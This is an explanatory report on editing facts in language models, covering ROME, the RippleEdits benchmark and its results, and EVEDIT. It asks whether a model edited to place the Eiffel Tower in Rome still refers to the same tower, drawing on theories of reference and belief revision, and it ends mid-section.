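# Whether an edited fact in a language model is still about the same entity

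## Editing a fact about an entity, and the question of reference

Knowledge editing alters a trained language model so that it gives a new answer about one fact. A well-known edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, made this edit in GPT-J, a 2021 model with six billion adjustable numbers (small by 2026 standards). They computed one change from the statement that the tower is in Rome, applied it to a single component of the model, and then tried prompts that did not mention Rome. When given the start of a sentence about getting from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, the edited model completed it with a train to Rome that takes five hours and fifty minutes. When given the start of a sentence about what is right across from the tower, it gave the Vatican, with the Colosseum a few blocks away.

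With other prompts, the edited model still places the Eiffel Tower in Paris. *But is it really in Rome?*, a write-up of informal tests mostly on the smaller model GPT-2, reports that the city depended on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt left out the words "Eiffel Tower", the model behaved like the unedited one. The write-up also raises the question of which tower the phrase "the famous tower in Paris" now refers to.

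That can be read as a complaint about a clumsy edit, but it also raises a question about reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. The edited model's output may still be about the iron tower on the Champ de Mars and get its location wrong, or it may be about some other tower, or about nothing in particular.

### What an edit changes

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a text, cut into short units called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. To write a passage, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The model's weights are the numbers that determine what the function does. Training on a large body of text sets them, and afterwards they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The model's internal states, also called hidden states or activations, are the numbers it computes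 anew for each text while producing its output. A GPT-style model computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token at each of its many layers. Each layer adds something to the vector from the layer before, and the model computes the next-token probabilities from the final layer's vector for the last token. In this report, "entity representation" means both the states and the weights through which a model produces its output about one entity.

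Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). This is only notation, and nothing inside the model has to resemble it. To test whether a model has a triple, Meng and colleagues turn the subject and relation into the start of a sentence and check whether the model's continuation matches the object. An edit replaces the object, in this case changing Paris to Rome. Locate-and-edit methods, such as the Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) used on the tower, change the weights that researchers think hold the fact. An in-context edit states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

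According to Meng and colleagues, a good edit overrides the old triple, changes related facts to stay consistent with the new one, and leaves unrelated facts untouched. If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should tell someone visiting the tower to book a flight to Rome, but it should still place the Louvre in Paris.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the related changes the ripple effect of an edit. They represent a model's knowledge as a set K of triples, and an edit δ as the replacement of (e, r, o) by (e, r, o′). The ripple effect R(δ) is the set of triples that the model must add, change or delete if K is to reflect the world as it would be after the edit. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, R(δ) includes (Eiffel Tower, country, Italy), because Rome is in Italy and location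 is transitive, but it does not include the tower's height. Cohen and colleagues call the size of R(δ) the severity of the edit. Moving Rome into France is severe because it also changes the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in Rome, whereas giving the musician Prince a new sibling changes far fewer other facts.

Editing methods often install the edited fact but miss its ripple effects. This was still a problem in 2026. Baser, Yildiz, Divakaran and colleagues (2026) address how to predict ripple effects in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) returns to them a few months later.

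### What it is for a name to denote something

To denote a thing, or refer to it, is to stand for that particular thing, whether or not what someone says about it is true. "The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome" is false because the name denotes a particular tower, and that tower is in Paris. Names are the standard example, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) also lists concepts, mental maps and pictures among the things that can refer. So it at least makes sense to ask whether something inside a model refers.

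Different expressions can refer to the same thing. "Prince Roger Nelson" is an alias of "Prince", another name for the same man. People can also pick out a thing with an identifying description, such as "the tower built for the 1889 Paris fair" for the Eiffel Tower. Philosophers disagree about how names and descriptions are related, and three positions matter here.

Descriptivism is the view that a name denotes whatever fits the descriptions associated with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces its classical form to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. In this form, a speaker who uses a name successfully associates it with a description that fits only its bearer. The description may differ between speakers, and one speaker's description may change over time. If the speaker has no description that singles out one thing, reference fails.

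Cluster theory loosens this by letting a name denote whatever fits enough of the associated descriptions, with the important ones counting for more, so some of them may be false of the bearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Names* describes Peter Strawson's 1959 version, in which the facts about Socrates that a group of speakers most often consider salient are combined into one composite description. The group's use of the name succeeds only if a reasonable proportion of that description is true of exactly one person. A year earlier, John Searle had required only that at least one member of the cluster be true of the bearer.

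On the causal-historical theory, which Peter Geach, Keith Donnellan and Saul Kripke developed around 1970, a name refers to the thing at the origin of the chain of uses that passed the name on. Someone dubs an object with a name, others pick the name up from that person, and each later speaker borrows the reference from an earlier one. The borrowers do not need a description that identifies the object, and they do not need to remember who they got the name from. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, adds that speakers usually ground a name in its bearer many times, through perceptual encounters after the dubbing. He also notes that a defender of the theory has to explain how a name's reference can change even though the dubbing is a fixed historical fact.

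### Three questions that are easily run together

Someone who asks whether the edited GPT-J is still "about" the Eiffel Tower might be asking about the name in its output, what its internal states represent, or whether those states are the same as before, and these questions can have different answers.

The first question is whether the words "Eiffel Tower" denote the tower when the edited model prints them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, discuss the general form of this question using two cases adapted from Hilary Putnam. In the first, Luke, a student who has read a single mistaken sentence about the mathematician Peano, texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. The text is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it, but it is still a claim about Peano, so Luke's use of the name refers to him. In the second, ants crawling through the sand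 happen to leave a trail in the shape of the same sentence, but the trail is not about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen argue, without claiming to settle the matter, that a model's words may be closer to Luke's than to the ants', since the text that the model learned from has a history leading back to Peano.

Whether a model's words refer to something is a separate question from what its internal states represent. A photocopier can produce a page on which "Eiffel Tower" refers to the Eiffel Tower, but no one thinks any part of the photocopier represents the tower. There is more evidence to consider for language models. Meng and colleagues scrambled the tokens of a subject's name, restored single internal states to their original values, and found that states at the last token of the name strongly affected whether the model recovered the right fact. They conclude that components in the middle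 layers take in an encoding of the subject and output memorized properties of it. This is good evidence about what the states do in the computation. Whether they thereby represent the tower, and what happens to that representation when an edit installs a false property, depends on one's view of what makes an internal state represent something in the world. Mandelkern and Linzen set aside a related question, whether the model itself refers as a speaker does, which can in principle have a different answer from whether its words refer.

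Finally, researchers can check whether the state is the same by comparing numbers, and ROME changes it by design. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the version Meng, Bau and colleagues published at a conference later in 2022, treats one weight matrix W as a store that returns a value vector v when it receives a key vector k. ROME takes the key from the last token of the subject's name, searches for a value that makes the model answer "Rome", and changes W so that Wk = v. The old matrix returned a different vector for that key, and the size of the change to W depends on the gap between the two vectors. After the edit, "Eiffel Tower" therefore produces a different state at that layer.

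This alone does not show that the name has stopped denoting the tower. Suppose a tutor corrects Luke, and he now texts that Peano did not prove the theorem. Luke's state of mind about Peano has changed, but his word "Peano" denotes the same man in both messages. Otherwise the second message would not correct the first. An edited model could be in the same position, if its words refer in the first place.

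Reference also shouldn't be tied to an unchanged state, because the state varies even without an edit. Meng and colleagues report that the key for a subject varies with the text before the name, so they average it over about fifty random openings. If a name kept its reference only while the state stayed exactly the same, "Eiffel Tower" would change its reference from one sentence to the next in an unedited model. Anyone who holds that an edit breaks reference has to explain which changes of state matter and why.

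### The possible verdicts

On the name in the edited model's output, five answers are open.

- It denotes the same entity and the model misdescribes it. The tower in Paris is what the output is about, and "it is across from the Vatican" is false of that tower, as Luke's first message is false of Peano.
- It denotes a different entity. This could be some real thing that fits the new output better than the tower does. It could also be an imagined tower in Rome, if names can denote imagined things.
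- It denotes no entity. No iron tower from 1889 stands in Rome, so a description that combines those details fits nothing, and on classical descriptivism a name that depends on that description would fail to refer.
- There is no determinate answer. Strawson imagined finding one man of whom half the composite description of Socrates was true and a second man of whom the other half was true. In that case, he thought, nobody could give a straightforward answer as to whether a given claim "about Socrates" was true. (He went on to say that there would turn out to be no such person as Socrates, which brings his case close to the verdict of no entity.) Mandelkern and Linzen mention another source of indeterminacy: a model's training text comes from many communities of speakers. They add that the same plausibly holds of people on a smaller scale.
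- It did not denote anything before the edit either. If a model's words are like the trail of the ants, the edit neither preserved a reference nor destroyed one.

The same list applies to the model's internal states, but the answer for them may differ from the answer for the printed name. A philosopher could hold that the name still refers to the tower, because of the name's history, but that the vectors the model uses to produce it no longer represent anything definite.

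### Why inconsistency is not yet evidence about reference

Studies of ripple effects measure consistency. Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark of several thousand edits, each with a set of test queries. They use only queries that the model answered correctly before the edit. For each query, the edited model generates at most twenty tokens, and its answer counts as correct if the expected object appears among them under any of its names. A low score shows that the edited model's answers are not consistent with each other in the way the new fact requires. Cohen and colleagues claim this much, and do not offer the benchmark as a test of what a name denotes.

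Drawing a conclusion about reference from the score requires another premise. One obvious candidate, that contradictory answers cannot be about the same thing, is doubtful because people often contradict themselves about a single thing. A tourist with a bad map can place a church on both sides of a river and still have the same church in mind. Similarly, if an edited model gives Rome as the tower's city and France as its country, the two answers cannot both be right, but the contradiction alone does not show that they are about different things.

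A model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome may still say that it is in France, which is true of the actual tower. If the ripple effect had gone through properly, the model would have answered "Italy" instead. That answer would be false of the tower, and so would the new answer about the nearest airport, and so on through R(δ). A failed ripple therefore leaves more of the original tower's descriptions in place than a successful one. If a name denotes whatever fits enough of the descriptions that go with it, there may be a stronger case that the inconsistent model is talking about the Eiffel Tower. On the causal-historical theory, the number of true answers does not determine what the name denotes, so the ripple score is relevant only if something else links it to the history of the name.

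## What an edit asks the model to suppose

What belongs in the ripple effect of an edit depends on the situation that the edit describes, and a bare triple fits several situations. The triple (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome) comes with no date, no source and no reason. Someone who found the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" on a scrap of newspaper could take it in at least four ways:

- Someone moved the tower. Engineers took it apart in Paris and put it up again in Rome.
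- People were mistaken. The tower was always in Rome, and everyone who placed it in Paris was wrong.
- Its builders might have chosen Rome. Nobody claims that the tower is there, and the sentence only introduces an imagined case.
- Another tower has the name. "Eiffel Tower" is what people call some tower in Rome, and the iron tower in Paris is still where it was.

The last reading is less far-fetched than it looks. Someone who hears that Paris is in Texas takes the sentence to be about the Texas town of that name, and doesn't conclude that the Louvre is in Texas.

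The table gives what should become of some related facts on each reading.

| Reading | Paris skyline | Builder | 1889 fair | Directions for visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone moved the tower | Had the tower until the move and lacks it now | Gustave Eiffel's company | The tower stood at the fair in Paris | Go to Rome |
| People were mistaken | Never had the tower, so the old photographs need another explanation | Probably Eiffel's company, though the records are now in doubt | The tower was not at a fair in Paris | Go to Rome; the guidebooks were always wrong |
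| Its builders might have chosen Rome | In the imagined case, never had the tower | Presumably Eiffel's company | In the imagined case, probably took place in Paris without the tower | Rome in the imagined case; an actual visitor still needs Paris |
| Another tower has the name | Unchanged | Eiffel's company for the tower in Paris, unknown for the one in Rome | Unchanged | Rome for the tower with the name, Paris for the iron one |

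The edited GPT-J's directions to the Eiffel Tower, which include a train from Berlin to Rome, do not show which reading, if any, the edit installed. A visitor who asks for the tower by name could be sent to Rome under any of them. Questions about the past distinguish the readings better. The right answer to "Where did the Eiffel Tower stand in 1900?" is Paris if the tower moved last year, but Rome if people were mistaken about where it was.

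If someone moved the tower, if people were mistaken about its location, or if its builders might have chosen Rome, then the same tower gets a new location and the only question is what else changes with it. If another tower has the name, the iron tower is unchanged and the model needs a new set of facts about a different object. For example, the triple (Eiffel Tower, built for, 1889 Paris fair) should survive if the tower moved, but not if the name belongs to another tower, which has no known connection to the fair. So we have to decide whether the edited triple is about the same thing as the old one before we can list the triples that ought to change.

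It can also be hard to tell whether an edit supposes a mistake about the tower or a second tower. Millions of people have photographed an iron tower on the Champ de Mars. If the Eiffel Tower was in Rome all along, they were presumably photographing another tower that everyone wrongly called by that name. But then the object in Paris is unchanged, and the edit has only given its name to something else.

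### A changed world, a corrected belief and an imagined case

Logicians have separate theories for changing a belief because the tower has moved and for changing it because it was wrong all along. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon call the first an update and the second a revision. An update changes stored knowledge to match a change in the world, such as a firm raising Joe's salary by 5%. Revision is for new information about a world that has stayed the same. The best-known rules for changing beliefs, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, are rules for revision, and Katsuno and Mendelzon argue that updates need very different ones.

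*Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) retells an example in which someone looks through an open door in poor light and sees that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. A robot is then told to put the book on the floor if it is on the table, and otherwise to do nothing. The new information, that the book is not on the table, is compatible with what the observer already believed, so an observer following the 1985 rules simply adds it and concludes that the magazine is on the table. But if the book was on the table at first, the magazine was on the floor, and it would still be there after the robot moved the book.

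An update treats each possible starting situation separately. If the book was on the table, the table is now empty, and if the magazine was there, it still is. The observer should therefore conclude that the book is on the floor and leave the magazine's position open. If the robot had done nothing and the light had merely improved, the same sentence about the book would have justified concluding that the magazine was on the table.

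Aravanis shows that some update procedures that satisfy Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules still put the magazine on the table. He adds a requirement that an update change nothing irrelevant to the new information, much as a good edit is supposed to leave unrelated facts untouched. In his formal setting, relevance depends on which elementary statements a sentence contains, and nobody has a list of the elementary statements that make up the facts about a tower.

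Attaching a time to every sentence is one way to distinguish an update from a revision, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains. An update about the tower adds "in Rome, now" and leaves "in Paris, 1889" in place, while a revision also changes the 1889 entry. The edited triple has no field for a time, so it could represent either operation.

Background knowledge might help determine whether an edit reports a change or corrects a mistake. Friedman and Halpern (1999), in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part II*, treat revision and update as the same operation starting from different initial beliefs, with revision starting from full confidence that the facts in question do not change. People know that footballers change clubs and that towers mostly stay where they are. "Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami" therefore naturally reads as reporting a change,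 and a model that has learned how often such things change could in principle treat it that way. Background knowledge helps much less with "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", because a secret relocation and a century-long mistake are both very unlikely.

Imagined cases need a different theory. Schwarz, in *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin*, summarises David Lewis's account: "if A were the case, then C" is true if C holds in the closest worlds where A holds. A world is a complete way things could be, and the closest worlds are those most similar to the actual one. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, ranks the criteria for similarity. The first is avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, the second is matching our history exactly for as long as possible, and the third is avoiding small violations. Approximate resemblance counts for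 little or nothing. The closest world therefore usually matches ours until shortly before the supposed event, departs from it through one small violation, and then follows the ordinary laws.

This ranking gives a fairly clear picture for "if Eiffel's company had built the tower in Rome": history runs as it did until some decision in the 1880s comes out differently. The result is odder for "if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome", which has no date. Worlds that match actual history exactly for longer count as closer, so the closest worlds may be ones where everything, including the 1889 fair, happened as it did until someone shipped the tower to Italy a few years ago. Even someone who has settled on an imagined case therefore has to decide when it departs from actual history.

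### Context that a bare edit leaves out

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, draw on the philosophy of belief revision to reach a similar diagnosis. They list twelve open problems, then train a model on a partly artificial world where they can calculate what a rational believer should conclude. Three of the problems are relevant to the readings of the tower edit, although the paper is not about reference.

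One is the problem of many possible worlds. Suppose someone learns from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and it is unclear what probability an edited model should give to "American" as Obama's nationality. Hase and colleagues point out that simple edits can cause the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he or she could live in many other places, and there is little reason to favor any one of them. The edit that puts the tower in Rome specifies the new location but leaves the tower's history just as open.

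Hase and colleagues bring in Lewis's similarity ranking as one proposal for choosing between such worlds, but it is doubtful that the ranking can do this. Lewis's theory is about what would have happened, whereas a person who learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots wants to know what is true. These two questions can have different answers. If the tower has in fact always been in Rome, then the many photographs of it in Paris still exist and need explaining. If Eiffel's company had built it in Rome, nobody would have taken those photographs.

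Another problem is complete corrigibility. People can change a corrigible system even where it has an incentive to stay as it is, and a fully corrigible language model would take on any edit to its beliefs. Hase and colleagues want to test editing methods on extreme edits, but nobody knows what the right answers are. For example, if the moon were made of cheese, did the Apollo missions bring back cheese and report it to the public as rock? They find it hard to imagine any plausible world that fits this edit, so there is no standard for scoring a model's answers. They allow that some edits, such as 2+2=5, may be so extreme that no method should have to handle them. They don't discuss whether the cheese moon would still be the moon, which someone could reasonably ask, since a ball of cheese in orbit would have to have formed quite differently.

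The third is missing context. Their example, the input "The Space Needle is in" with the output "London", is almost the same as the tower edit. The Space Needle is an observation tower in Seattle. In a conversation, the listener would know whether the speaker was describing a novel, a relocation or a replica. The editing method gets only the two strings, with no source to indicate whether a model should accept the claim or treat it as an attempt to plant a falsehood. Hase and colleagues regard the task as underdefined until researchers decide which of these behaviours they want.

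Hase and colleagues also question whose beliefs an edit changes. They draw on earlier work suggesting that a language model has no beliefs of its own and produces text as various writers would write it. On this view, an edit without context doesn't specify which of those writers has changed their mind. This could be one reason an edit shows up with some prompts and not with others. They note, though, that training a model to give truthful answers may move it towards a single set of beliefs. If this view is right, the question of which tower "the model" means by the name may have many answers.

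### Where benchmark answers come from

A benchmark needs a definite list of correct answers, so building one requires settling these matters. Cohen and colleagues' RippleEdits takes its answers from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples. An edit changes only the object of a triple, and the subject, e, stays the same throughout.

The test queries all assume that the edited entity, e, is still the same entity after the edit. To check that unrelated facts survive, Cohen and colleagues collect the triples in which e is the subject and keep those whose relations do not depend on the edited one. If the edit gives Prince a new sibling, his mother should stay the same. To check that the new fact combines with others, they collect triples in which e is the object. Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so the founder of Paisley Park Records should have the new sibling too. They also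 expect the model to give the new object when a query uses any of e's aliases in the database.

These answers are correct only if the "Prince" of the edited triple is the man with that mother and that record label. If the edit were about some other Prince, the founder of Paisley Park Records should still have the same siblings as before, and a model that gave this answer would lose points despite being consistent. Holding the subject fixed is the natural way to test whether a model applies a change to related facts, but a RippleEdits score therefore cannot serve as an independent test of whether the entity stayed the same, because the answers are scored on the assumption that it did.

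The benchmark mixes the other readings. Some of its edits are facts that had recently been added to Wikidata, which represent news an older model has missed. Others are random false facts, which Cohen and colleagues describe as simulating the correction of a model's errors, such as naming Frankfurt as the capital of Germany. Others give false properties to popular entities. The same rules generate the expected answers for all of these edits, whether they represent updates, revisions or fictions.

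In the example of moving Rome into France, the expected change of language from Italian to French depends on when Rome is supposed to have become French. The change is plausible if Rome had been French for centuries, but if France had annexed the city last week, Romans would still speak Italian.

For their in-context edits, Cohen and colleagues use a prompt of the form "Imagine that ... would have been ...", because a counterfactual can conflict with what the model has learned. For the tower, the prompt would be "Imagine that Rome would have been the location of the Eiffel Tower." They use this wording, which presents the new fact as imagined, even for recent facts that are true. An edit to the weights includes no instruction about how to take the new fact, so when they compare the two kinds of edit, some of the difference in scores could come from the instruction to imagine.

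### Describing an event instead of a bare fact

One remedy is to edit with a description of what happened. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose this in *EVEDIT* after a logical analysis of what goes wrong with bare triples. Their "deduction anchor" is the set of facts that someone assumes will stay true throughout an edit. The "editing boundary" is everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together, and any old fact that contradicts anything within the boundary must be discarded.

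Their example puts the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo. If the anchor is empty, nothing follows about the tower's country, because even "Tokyo is in Japan" is unavailable as a premise. Liu and colleagues attribute the opposite assumption to Cohen and colleagues, that the anchor contains every old fact the edit does not directly contradict. This also fails, because "Tokyo is in Japan" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France" are each compatible with the edit, but the three cannot all be true. An anchor that keeps both leads to a contradiction, from which everything follows in classical logic.

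A language model does not start asserting every sentence when it is given a contradiction. Liu and colleagues predicted that it would become less certain, because it cannot give a high probability to two conflicting answers at once. They stated in the prompt that one city was near a city in another country, then asked which country the first city was in. The models' confidence in their top answer fell, and it seemed to fall further in models that were better at reasoning.

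The paper also proves that a consistent anchor always exists for edits of this kind. The proof goes through the old facts in order and keeps each one that is consistent with the edit and the facts already kept. The result depends on the order, and logic alone does not determine which order to use. If "Tokyo is in Japan" comes first, the tower ends up in Japan, and if "The Eiffel Tower is in France" comes first, Tokyo ends up in France.

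The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on belief revision describes two believers who differ in this way. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob doesn't. Similarly, a model might have learned that the Eiffel Tower is in France from sentences that say so, or it might infer this from the tower's being in Paris. The same edit could reasonably preserve "France" in one model and remove it from the other.

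Describing an edit as an event narrows what the model is asked to suppose. Liu and colleagues began with CounterFact, the collection of false facts that Meng and colleagues had used to test ROME. They had GPT-3.5-turbo discard about 7,000 of the 21,918 edits because they could not come about as future events, and write short stories for the rest. In one, the musician Toko Yasuda is a professional violinist until 2023, takes up the piano in 2024 and prepares a concert for 2025. In another, the band Anaal Nathrakh, which formed in Birmingham, relocates to Philadelphia. With stories like these, the model is asked to suppose that the world has changed, not that an old error has been corrected or that history went differently. Edits to a person's birthplace are excluded, because a birthplace cannot change in the future.

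Describing an event in the prompt made models more certain of their answers than stating a bare fact did. Getting the event into the weights was harder. An automatic rating measured how well answers to questions about a single event agreed with that event. The unedited LLaMA2-7B-chat scored 0.35, and the same model scored 0.34 after a ROME edit. Liu and colleagues' method, which trains the model to recite the event before it answers, scored 0.52, while putting the event in the prompt scored 0.74. When the event did not contain the answer to a question, such as how many hours a day Yasuda practises, the model trained with Liu and colleagues' method answered "I don't know" only about a third of the time.

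A description like this mostly settles whether the world changed or people were mistaken, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one with too little detail still leaves questions open. It also comes closer than a triple to identifying the entity, since the story about Yasuda connects the pianist of 2025 to the violinist of 2023. But an edited model may not reproduce that connection. After an edit with PMET, another locate-and-edit method, LLaMA2 answered a question about Yasuda by calling her a fictional character.

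The formal analysis assumes that a name stands for the same entity before and after an edit. An anchor is a set of sentences that stay true, and keeping "The Eiffel Tower is made of iron" through an edit preserves the old fact only if the name still stands for the same tower. Even an exact description of what happened to an object can leave open whether the name still refers to it. In the late 1960s, an American businessman bought London Bridge and had its stones shipped to Arizona, where they now cover the outside of a bridge at Lake Havasu City. "London Bridge is in Arizona" is true of the bridge he bought, but in London the name now refers to its replacement across the Thames.

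## Tests of whether related facts change, and their results

Once someone has chosen the facts that ought to change with an edit, testing them is fairly routine. Researchers edit the model, ask it about those facts and count the answers. They still use RippleEdits, a benchmark that Cohen and colleagues published in 2023. An edited model often gives neither the old answer nor the new one, so failing to give the new answer doesn't mean it has kept the old one.

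### Six kinds of related fact

Cohen and colleagues test facts within two steps of the edit in Wikidata's network of triples and sort them into six groups. Their main example is an edit that gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

- Logical generalization covers facts that follow from the logic of the relation. Being siblings is symmetric, so if Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's.
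- Compositionality I combines the edit with a fact about the new object. If Carminowe had a profession, it should now be among the professions of Prince's siblings.
- Compositionality II reaches the edited entity from somewhere else, as in the earlier question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records.
- Subject aliasing repeats the edited fact under another name. Carminowe should also be the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson.
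- Preservation applies to relations that can have several objects. Tyka Nelson, Prince's actual sister, should still be his sibling after the edit.
- Relation specificity covers other facts about the entity that do not depend on the edited one, such as who Prince's mother is.

Suppose an edit changes (e, r, o) to (e, r, o′), and q is a second relation. If q links o to z and o′ to z′, compositionality I requires (e, r then q, z) to become (e, r then q, z′). If q links another entity d to e, compositionality II requires (d, q then r, o) to become (d, q then r, o′).

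Preservation and relation specificity test whether the change stops where it should, and the other four groups test whether it spreads far enough. Deciding which facts should change takes some judgement. For each relation, Cohen and colleagues listed by hand the other relations that depend on it and wrote rules for working out the new answers. One rule gives a person the same mother as their sibling. In the example, this rule would change Prince's mother to Carminowe's, but the relation specificity test expects Prince's mother to stay the same. Someone who learned that Prince had an unknown brother would more likely conclude that Carminowe was also the son of Prince's mother, or that the two were half-brothers.

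### How the benchmark works

RippleEdits has three subsets. One contains 2,000 recent facts that people entered in Wikidata during a period of 250 days after July 2022. Another contains 1,000 false edits about entities sampled at random, from obscure ones to well-documented ones. The last contains 1,000 false edits about popular entities, whose Wikipedia pages were among the thousand most viewed in at least one month from 2020 to 2022. (The paper's abstract puts the total at 5,000 edits, but the subsets add up to 4,000.)

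To make a false edit, Cohen and colleagues took the new object from another triple with the same relation, so that a city replaced a city and a spouse replaced a spouse. One edit changed Bill Gates's spouse to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina. They wrote a sentence template for each of 54 relations, and a program filled in the templates to produce about 19 to 27 queries per edit on average. They read 200 of the queries and found that all of them made sense and 98.5% were grammatical.

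In these tests, an edit counts only if the model gives the new fact when asked for it directly, and a query counts only if the model could answer it before the edit. A low score therefore can't be explained by a failed edit or by the model never having known the entity. This filter removes many queries about obscure entities. For GPT-2, 29% of the queries on recent facts remained, compared with 71% of those on popular entities. The scores therefore mostly reflect edits to entities the model already had some correct information about. Those are also the edits that matter for whether an edited representation is still about the same thing.

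Cohen and colleagues tested ROME and two other methods of editing weights. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, and MEND trains a separate network to turn a single example into a small weight change. They used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), GPT-J (6 billion), LLaMA (7 billion) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), but did not test every method on every model. They compared these methods with in-context edits, which they also tested on a version of GPT-3 (175 billion).

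### What happened after edits to the weights

Averaged over the six groups, the weight edits scored between 38% and 66%, depending on the model, the method and the subset. Subject aliasing was the most reliable group, at 86.8% or more in every setting.

These averages overstate how well the methods work. For MEMIT on GPT-2 and popular entities, the average is 49.6%, but that includes scores of 100% on aliasing and on preservation. On the other four tests, the model scored 45.2% and 21.2% for the two kinds of composition, 24.3% for relation specificity and 6.7% for logical generalization, an average of about 24%. The preservation test also has only about one query for every two edits, and it is easy to pass because the model only has to name any one of the entity's other original objects.

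Popular entities were much harder to edit consistently. On logical generalization, ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for random entities and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that edits to popular entities are more severe, since the average subject in the popular subset has 115 triples in Wikidata, compared with 13 in the random subset. Another possible reason is that the training text explicitly states the old consequences of a famous fact many times. If thousands of sentences place the Eiffel Tower in France, the model can produce the country without deriving it from the city, so an edit to the city may not change the country.

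The low scores on relation specificity may be more surprising, since these facts only have to stay the same. On GPT-2, averaged over the three subsets, accuracy was 34.4% after edits with MEND, 37.6% with ROME and 39.1% with MEMIT. The model had answered all of these queries correctly before the edit, so changing one unrelated fact about an entity made it lose roughly six in ten of the tested facts about that entity.

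The same edit may also have damaged the model's answers about the tower's builder or height, which were not meant to change. An edit that fails to change related facts may therefore leave fewer of the original tower's descriptions in place than suggested earlier. Any count of the true descriptions that survive an edit has to subtract this damage, which a score for propagation alone does not include.

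A method's success with one kind of consequence does not reliably predict its success with another. MEND did better than ROME and MEMIT on logical generalization with GPT-2 (39.1%, against 26.5% and 29.0%), but much worse on both kinds of composition, where it scored 17.0% and 13.6% while the other two scored between 35% and 40%.

### Old answers, abstentions and noise

Cohen and colleagues took two editing methods on three models, sampled 200 failures from each, and sorted them by hand. The model sometimes kept its old answer and sometimes abstained, with text such as "unknown" or "a mystery". They counted the remaining failures, which gave a wrong object or unrelated text, as noise.

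| Model | Method | Old answer kept | Abstention | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-2 | In-context edit | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| GPT-NeoX | ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-NeoX | In-context edit | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| LLaMA | ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| LLaMA | In-context edit | 11% | 71% | 18% |

The old answer accounts for less than a third of the failures in every row. This doesn't fit the simple picture in which an edit changes one answer and leaves the rest of the model's information about the entity unchanged.

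However, the table probably understates how often a model keeps an old answer that should have changed. The samples seem to include queries that test relation specificity and preservation. The old answer is correct for those queries, so a failure on them can only be an abstention or noise. If they are included, old answers must make up a larger share of the failures to propagate than the table shows.

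Abstention isn't always a mistake. Changing Bill Gates's spouse to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina doesn't determine who his children are, so "unknown" may be as good an answer as any to a question about them. The benchmark can't give credit for that answer because each query has a definite expected object.

### Edits in the prompt

In-context edits scored better overall, beating ROME by an average of more than 10 points across the subsets on GPT-NeoX and 29 points on LLaMA. GPT-3 with in-context edits averaged 82.8% on recent facts, 90.3% on random entities and 77.7% on popular ones. It also kept most facts unrelated to the edit, scoring 83.8% on relation specificity for popular entities.

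An in-context edit doesn't change LLaMA's weights, so the higher score for these edits is evidence that LLaMA can often work out the consequences of a new fact. It can't do this reliably when ROME has written the fact into its weights. The comparison is a little uneven, because each method's score leaves out its own failed edits and only the in-context prompts include the instruction to imagine, but the 29-point gap is large.

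Logical generalization remained difficult even with the new fact in the prompt. GPT-3 scored 33.3% for recent facts and 31.0% for popular entities, worse than the much smaller LLaMA. Cohen and colleagues examined 100 of these queries for each model and found that GPT-3 abstained on 49% and LLaMA on 28%. Some of GPT-3's low score may therefore come from declining to answer when the supposition is odd, rather than from an inability to reason from it.

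For ROME, accuracy rose with model size across versions from 345 million to 20 billion parameters. Size mattered less for in-context edits, where the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA did about as well as GPT-3, or better, on the recent and popular subsets. Neither finding is strong evidence about models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because RippleEdits allows twenty tokens per answer, which leaves little room to recall the edited fact and then derive something from it.

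### An experiment with an ideal believer

All the answers in RippleEdits follow with certainty from the edit and the rules that its designers chose. Many ordinary consequences of a changed fact are only probable. For example, if someone turns out to have studied at a different university, they may well have a different job too. Hase and colleagues used their partly artificial world to test probable consequences like this one.

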